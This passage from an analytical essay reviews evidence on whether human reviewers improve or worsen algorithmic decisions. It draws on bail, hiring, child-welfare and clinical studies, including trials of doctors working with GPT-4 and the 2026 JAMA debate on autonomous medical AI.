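Melton also found that poor predictors who were allowed to use the actuarial table did as well as the good predictors. Seeing a rule's output can therefore make people more accurate than they would be alone but still less accurate than the rule. An agency that gives its staff a rule may see their predictions improve and conclude that the combination works, without checking how accurate the rule would have been by itself. The argument against mandatory review depends on comparing the staff's predictions with those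 of the rule alone.

Dawes and colleagues describe two later tests. In 1968, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis in MMPI profiles. The experts' judgments were less valid than the rule, which was right about 70% of the time. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen designed a similar test in which participants identified the winners of the Most Valuable Player award in baseball's National League between 1940 and 1961, excluding pitchers. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time.

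Anyone who followed that rule every time would have got 14 answers right. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, so their departures from the rule lost more correct answers than they gained. The knowledgeable group did worse than the other group, even though they were probably more likely to remember some of the winners. Participants' reports suggest that the knowledgeable group did worse because they used the rule less often.

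These experiments are a limited test of human review. Goldberg's experts used the same MMPI profiles as the rule, so they had no private information comparable to a broken leg. The baseball fans might have remembered who won, but they were answering questions about the past rather than predicting. Melton's counselors had extra information from their interviews, but the result for those who knew the equation's prediction was borderline.

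Experts with private information have sometimes predicted better than a rule. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on measurements of their condition. The doctor had seen the test results, taken each patient's history and examined them in person. If that doctor had been reviewing the score's predictions, overrides might well have improved them. But a later version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital. A hospital that adopted it would have to check again whether overrides helped, because overrides that had improved on the old score could make the new one less accurate.

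## What happens when judges, managers and caseworkers can override

Judges, managers and caseworkers often have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. Their records can show whether overriding the algorithm improves decisions, but only if researchers solve a problem that laboratory studies avoid.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Court records later show whether a released defendant came back for his court dates and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the judge whose skill is in question also determines which outcomes can be observed.

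Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss a court date. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Of those 70, 8 missed a court date. The judge kept the algorithm's other ten choices in jail, so the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 8, which is better than the judge's 12, to 18, which is much worse, depending on how many of the ten would have missed court.

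A researcher could assume that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. That is reasonable if the judge knew only those facts. But if the judge jailed them for something missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness, they were riskier than the released defendants, and the assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is.

### New York's judges and an algorithm they never saw

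Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, complain that early comparisons of experts with rules largely ignored this problem. Their study used records on 758,027 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk judges are supposed to consider at a bail hearing under New York law.

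The analysis began with defendants the judges had released, whose outcomes are known. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. So the judges had not picked out a safe subset of this group, though they may have known about the risk and accepted it.

To test that possibility, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so both kinds saw similar defendants. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13 more defendants per hundred and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Choosing the additional defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 6.3 more jailed per hundred, or a 32.9% reduction with 13 more. The comparison avoids the problem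 of selective labels because the additional defendants are drawn from those the lenient judges released, whose behavior after release is on record.

Letting the algorithm make every decision is harder to evaluate, because it would release some people the judges jailed, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from released defendants with similar records. They found that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, although the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges had seen that was missing from the data.

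Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The model released defendants in order of how likely the judges were to release someone with that record, and it did much better than the judges. Something outside the recorded data influenced the judges and, on the whole, made their decisions worse.

These judges never saw the algorithm, though they did receive a recommendation from a simple six-item checklist, so the study is evidence for premise 1 rather than premise 2. A later analysis of the same data also gives a reason not to replace every decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors about risk. A statistical model clearly improved on the judges when it replaced only the decisions where such errors occurred. When it replaced every decision, whether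 it did better than the judges depended on how one weighed the two kinds of mistake.

### Sixty-two judges with the power to override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Their paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

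Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

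A judge may accept the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk but override it because she thinks the city should release more of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants, and 16% of those commit misconduct, meaning that they miss court or get arrested again. The researchers move the algorithm's cut-off until it also releases 90%. If 14% of the people it chooses would commit misconduct, the judge's discretion has raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. A judge who overrides only because she prefers a different release rate would show no difference.

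Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the 14% because of selective labels, since the algorithm would have released some people the judge jailed. Their estimate relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges cover the court around the clock in rotating shifts, so defendants who arrive at similar times get different judges more or less by chance. For each cut-off, the researchers took the defendants with scores below it and plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which gives the misconduct rate to expect if everyone in the group went free. Many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the line often didn't have to extend far.

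Without this use of chance assignment, the data would only show that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The figure would be 98% if every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and 0% if every one would have committed misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This last estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all of the judges.

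These results are more believable because there was no clear relationship between how many people a judge jailed and how much misconduct there was among those the judge released. If judges had been jailing the riskiest people, those who jailed more should have had less misconduct among the people they released.

The study also estimates that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, because more defendants would have been free. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants were released and committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, it would have been nearly 15.

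### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they were similar in experience, gender, race, political affiliation and legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates were usually too imprecise to judge individuals reliably. The researchers therefore put a judge in the better group if the estimated chance that he or she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous standard that even a judge with an 85%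 chance of being worse would meet. As a group, though, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the others was 3.5 points above it.

Both groups of judges used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way. Models built from those facts to mimic each group produced almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed their model, and the others did worse than theirs. In terms of the lens model equation, the better judges tended to depart from a formula in the right direction. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how well they used private information.

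The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officer's warnings, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, even though the report didn't show what a defendant could afford. As a result, they may have released risky people who could pay and jailed safe people who couldn't.

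Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Dawes described this influence of vivid cases.

Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they set money bail. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

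### What the bail result assumes

The estimates assume that the line through the judges' results stays straight where there are few or no judges to check it. Angelova and colleagues also tried curved lines, and a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

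The estimates also assume that judges are trying to do what the researchers measured. A judge who worries only about violence might look unskilled because the people she releases often miss court. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and also weighted each offense by its cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

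This assumption suits bail because the city's law gives judges one goal. It would not suit sentencing, where a judge may also consider remorse or deserved punishment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges' departures from a risk tool were related to the offender's age, job and marital status. Those departures were generally lenient, but departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. Judges may have made some of these overrides out of mercy and others out of prejudice.

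A less obvious assumption is that a defendant's behavior doesn't depend on which judge releases him. The better judges were more likely to require drug treatment or supervision as a condition of release. If the conditions prevented some misconduct, part of those judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than from predicting who was risky. An algorithm that only chooses between jail and release would lose that benefit, although an agency could keep it by having someone else arrange the treatment.

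The setting also limits how far the result applies. These judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers with an hour for each file might do better, or they might react to more irrelevant details.

### Hiring managers who override often

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li of hiring managers who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Managers who overrode it often ended up with worse hires overall. This agrees with premise 2 and suggests that frequent overrides probably don't come from superior knowledge. But because the study compares managers with one another, it doesn't show that a manager who makes two exceptions a year should make none. Among the bail judges, the override rate didn't predict performance at all, so an employer or a court can't identify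 good reviewers from that rate alone.

### Incentives to follow and reasons to refuse

Reviewers may follow or reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, a new policy recommended that they not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail became about 40% more common for cases just below the cutoff.

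Some of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the predictions before the policy required them to look. Albright estimates that judges had used them in about 80% of cases, and attributes an increase of 30 to 40% to the recommendation itself. The effect also appeared among people with a minor charge and no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a score, yet decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

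Albright argues that judges follow a recommendation because they can then share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this account, though judges may also have complied because they took the recommendation as official policy. Either way, a judge's agreement with an algorithm's recommendation is weak evidence that the judge has checked it.

Algorithm aversion works in the opposite direction. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015, people could use an algorithm or human judgment to make forecasts, such as predicting MBA students' performance from their admissions data. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Any rule for predicting behavior will make many visible mistakes, so regular users will have many reasons to abandon it, even if their own error rate is higher.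 *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce this aversion, and that some users will knowingly accept lower accuracy for that control.

### Caseworkers who saw faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case where rejecting the algorithm was often right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. The county gave them a tool that uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

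Some time after the tool went into use, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros for facts that were in the records, so some families had the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

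The workers could do this because they had the caller's account and could look at the records, including some of the facts missing from the score. They did not have to predict better than a working algorithm. Most of the errors were also small, so the study doesn't test what happens when a system fails badly.

The study measures success against the corrected score. It shows that workers' decisions moved toward what the tool would have recommended without the fault. It does not show that more children were safe as a result, or whether the harm from overriding correct scores outweighed the benefit of overriding faulty ones.

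Reviewers don't always catch such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The most direct challenge to premise 2 comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial's first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which takes a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history and scores their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either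 cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. The decisions compared with the tool's recommendations as follows:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
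|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from about 70% to about 75%. When a judge disagreed with the tool, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

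Random assignment gets around selective labels here too. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of those 75 without the recommendation and 63 with it, he requires cash bail from 15 without it and 12 with it. The difference is three whatever the true total is, so the total doesn't need to be known. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

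No group in the trial had the tool decide alone, so to compare it with the judge, the researchers calculated the range of results that the missing outcomes allowed. Even at the end of the range most favorable to the tool, it would have required cash bail more often than the judge from people who would have caused no trouble. For new violent crime, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. A large language model they tested, which would now be at least two years old, also did worse than the judge. Because the data were interim, the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

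### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic results comes from the algorithm's threshold for recommending cash bail. The Wisconsin tool recommended it for about 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent offense. If that is roughly the rate to expect on release, at least 31% of all defendants would have been recommended for cash bail by the tool but would not have been violent. The judge could have made this error for at most 25%, even by choosing people at random. On this measure, the tool would have done worse than the judge even if it had ranked every defendant perfectly.

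Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by moving the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. They therefore compared how well the judges and the algorithm tell risky defendants from safe ones, which can't be determined from the Wisconsin false-alarm figures. But a court that stopped reviewing recommendations would have to follow them at the cut-off the tool actually used. In Dane County, that would have meant cash bail for many more people. A county that considers unnecessary bail a serious harm would have a good reason to keep the judge's review, or to change the cut-off before ending it.

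In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, close to the 83% the judges released. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the estimated misconduct rate among released defendants would have been 13.8%, compared with the actual 15.9%. Premise 2 therefore holds for the algorithm as that city used it, even without an adjusted cut-off.

Differences in reviewers' skill could also explain some of the disagreement. Judges in the same city, with the same algorithm and the same reports, ranged from clearly worse than the algorithm to better than it. Studies of a court whose judges resemble the best 10% and a court with typical judges could therefore get opposite results and both be correct.

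The Allegheny workers differ from the bail judges mainly in the kind of mistake they could correct. A worker doesn't need special skill at forecasting to see that a score is low even though the records show earlier investigations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests letting people override predictions for this sort of reason, when the data contain errors or the case is unusual.

Catching such errors justifies a general power to override only if the errors are common enough. Suppose reviewers' ordinary overrides reduce the number of correct decisions by two in every hundred cases, and reviewers catch half of the cases in which bad data have reversed a recommendation. Review then improves accuracy only if bad data reverse more than 4% of recommendations. An agency's rate might be above 4% while a fault like Allegheny's goes unnoticed, then fall below it once someone repairs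 the software.

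## Doctors and other experts working with AI systems

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of selective labels because researchers can choose cases whose correct answers they already know. They give the same kind of case to people, to an AI system, and to people who can see the system's output, and compare the three scores. This shows whether there is synergy, meaning that a person and an algorithm together outperform whichever of them does better alone.

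Most of these experiments test AI advice rather than review in the strict sense. A reviewer starts with an algorithm's decision, which stands unless the reviewer changes it, whereas a doctor with an AI adviser starts with a patient, or a description of one, and has to give an answer after reading the advice. In both cases a person sees an output and makes the final decision, so experiments with advisers are still relevant to premise 2, the claim that overrides lower accuracy on average. But someone who has to write a diagnosis may depart from the AI more often than someone who only has to approve one.

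### People and AI in 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two combined. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input.

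People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

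The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37). The case against mandatory review assumes that the algorithm is at least as accurate as the expert, so the second result is the relevant one, and it supports premise 2.

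Using the same design for two tasks, one group of researchers found that people with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one and better on the other. Participants saw an AI's prediction for each case, and for some cases they also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

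Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The arithmetic of overrides offers another explanation, and both may be true. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so a loss of four points relative to the AI alone means that most overrides were wrong. If people overrode the AI in 20% of cases, only 40% of those overrides were right. People who do little better than a coin toss on their own would have to choose their overrides very well to improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time. In the bird task, people were already more accurate than the AI, and it could help by correcting some of the 19% they got wrong.

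The type of task also mattered. For decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27. For tasks such as writing or making images, it was 0.19, though the confidence interval included zero. Legal requirements for review mostly concern decisions. Giving people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its output made no significant difference, which suggests that a better display may not fix the problem.

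An agency shouldn't treat −0.54 as a forecast for its own system, because the results varied widely. Chance accounts for only a small part of that variation, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined left much of it unexplained. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people recruited online, who had no responsibility for the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble those used in practice. Comparing the human-AI team with the better partner is slightly harsh on the team when the human and the AI perform similarly, because part of the better partner's lead may be luck. That can't matter much in cases like the hotel reviews, where the AI was far ahead.

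### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

The typical experiment gave participants little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how each experiment in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis was set up. Participants usually had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. They learned the outcomes, and so whether their answers had been right, in only ten of the 74 studies.

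Those ten had somewhat better results. The estimated g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of −0.48 to −0.11. With both, g was 0.30, but the interval was −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate comes from only 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues think explanations help once people can find out how often the AI is wrong despite a convincing explanation.

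No study in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about these ten studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues checked the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. They acknowledge that only experiments that vary feedback can establish whether it causes the difference.

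In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. A reviewer who learns to follow a better AI every time will match its accuracy, but the review won't improve on it. To do that, a reviewer has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong, which takes feedback on individual outcomes that bail judges and parole boards rarely get.

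### Doctors with an AI adviser

Many of the comparisons with trained experts come from medicine. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes what appears to be the same review. It reports that clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians without it, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. These results are close to what Vaccaro and colleagues found across all fields.

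A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues drew the most attention to the problem. Doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions, using either conventional resources or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, although the model scored much higher on its own. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources, 76% for doctors with GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

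The doctors may never have received good advice, so the result doesn't show that they rejected it. They had to decide what to ask the chatbot, and someone who asks about one symptom gets a different answer from someone who pastes in the whole case. Goh and colleagues themselves suggested that the doctors lacked skill in prompting. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, adds that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced system. A reviewer who receives an algorithm's recommendation doesn't have to prompt for it, so the trial is weak evidence about review.

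A follow-up trial removed much of that difficulty. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same written cases and the same scoring with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to analyze the whole case, list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. Seventy American doctors took part, almost all of them in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six cases. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, with conventional resources, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. The average scores were:

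| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median score was close to 90%, about the same as in the 2024 trial, and the doctors' starting scores were also nearly the same. A better model therefore can't explain why doctors gained seven to ten points this time, compared with two last time. The most likely reason is that every doctor now saw a full answer from the AI.

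Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the doctors with AI and the AI alone, but that isn't evidence that the two are equally accurate. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points between its two groups of doctors, so it could easily have missed the doctors with AI scoring two to five points below the AI alone. A gap of that size would matter for a hospital with thousands of patients.

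In both trials the AI advised doctors, and neither trial tested doctors as reviewers of the AI's decisions. The group that saw the AI's analysis first came closest to reviewing it, because those doctors could accept it or depart from it. But they had the same written description as the AI, so they had no information that it lacked. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, ask another question, or notice that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. Experiments with written cases exclude the facts most likely to justify overriding the AI, and they also don't require the AI to find out which facts matter.

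### When the advice is wrong

Supporters of review often have a different situation in mind, where the AI makes a serious mistake and a person catches it. Researchers have tested this by planting mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Lahore, Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the doctors, three of the AI's six suggestions contained errors.

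These doctors averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice was accurate throughout. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost about 23 points on each. One of these cases was a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the file. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

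Jabbour and colleagues found a similar result in a 2023 American study. They asked 457 clinicians in 13 states to assess written cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

These experiments are good evidence of automation bias, but they don't show that review makes an AI less accurate, because neither result compares the doctors with the flawed AI. Suppose an AI gets three of six cases wrong, and a doctor corrects two of the errors and leaves the rest alone. Review would then have raised accuracy from three cases out of six to five, even though a doctor with flawless advice might have done better.

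A reviewer who approves everything out of automation bias leaves the algorithm's accuracy unchanged. This weakens the case for review as a safeguard, but it doesn't support premise 2, which requires that reviewers change correct decisions. Algorithm aversion can lead reviewers to make such changes. The same doctor may show both biases, for instance by accepting a wrong diagnosis that sounds familiar and rejecting a correct one that sounds strange.

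How often reviewers catch errors probably depends on what they have to check. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could compare a faulty score with the family's records. Likewise, anyone who looked in the file for the muscle test result in the Lahore case would have found that it wasn't there. A wrong diagnosis with no invented evidence is harder to detect, because the doctor has to diagnose the patient better than the AI did.

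### The JAMA article on physician supervision

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They apply something close to premises 1 and 2 to medicine. They argue that AI already does better than doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing, and managing some chronic diseases, and that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who supervises it will probably make care worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

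Some of the evidence for the first step comes from large differences in test scores. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) gives results for OpenAI's o3 model and Google's AMIE system. Hindustan Times reports on MIRA, an autonomous system that researchers tested on simulated health records. *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (Hindustan Times) describes a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes of real patients at a Boston emergency department.

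| System | Cases | Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 76 emergency patients, from their notes | Exact or very close diagnosis | 67% | 55% and 50% (two doctors) |
| o3 | 377 complex cases; doctors saw 302 of them | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% |
| MIRA | 311 cases in simulated records | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| AMIE | 159 simulated consultations | Appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |

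These figures compare AI with doctors, not with doctors who reviewed its answers, so they are evidence only for premise 1. With only 76 patients, a score of 67% is consistent with a true rate between about 56% and 77%, and the low end of that range is just above the score of the better of the two doctors. In another of the article's examples, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors in 56 difficult cases, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

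An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, a blog post criticizing the *Science* paper, points to another experiment in the paper, which tested how well o1-preview identified diagnoses that a doctor must not miss because the patient could die. The model did about as well as GPT-4, senior doctors and residents. If missing one of these diagnoses is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a hospital would want to know whether the model or its doctors identify them better before it stopped requiring human review.

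The article bases its second step, that supervision lowers accuracy, on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, the review of 52 studies and the 2024 trial with GPT-4. It also cites algorithm aversion, which appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among highly trained experts. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and the authors think the two work best together. That exception fits the meta-analysis, in which combinations of people and AI did well when people alone outperformed the AI.

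This evidence supports the case against supervision less strongly than the article suggests. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, but all of them appeared before mid-2023, and the 2024 trial may have measured how well doctors use a chatbot. In the 2026 trial, doctors who were given the AI's full answer scored close to the AI. Supervision may still reduce accuracy, as the article claims, but the 2026 trial suggests a loss of a few points on written cases rather than the 16 points found in the 2024 trial.

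The article also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. In reply, epocrates notes that newer models have replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 as well. Newer models probably do better alone, which would strengthen premise 1, but that doesn't show how doctors will use their advice. If a newer model is wrong less often, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly, but doctors may also learn to override a more reliable system less often.

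Two of the authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that uses AI to care for patients, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their interest is a good reason to check their selection of studies carefully, but it doesn't justify rejecting the argument.

### From written cases to patients

Most replies to the article concern how much these tests differ from patient care. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that many of the studies were simulations and unblinded, and that not all of them supported the thesis. He told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", which is also the AMA's official position. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that call for AI to assist doctors under their oversight and not to decide autonomously.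 The physician Vinay Prasad, by contrast, was surprised that anyone would deny that AI alone might eventually make some decisions better than a doctor with AI.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the argument than Whyte does. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that AI will do as well with patients who don't know which facts are relevant. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it was given a prepared description.

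*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant changed "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a "bad headache", which Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real patient would not have done. They add that experts judged AMIE better than doctors at drawing out a patient's complaint, rating AMIE favorably in 97% of cases and doctors in 50%. Both points have some force, but AMIE questioned actors. An actor with a script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient, so these studies leave Wachter's question open.

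Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who had access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. The doctors' decisions were worse than the AI's recommendations. Of these medical studies, this one comes closest to testing human review, because the doctors could change a recommendation for a real patient and use whatever they learned during the visit.

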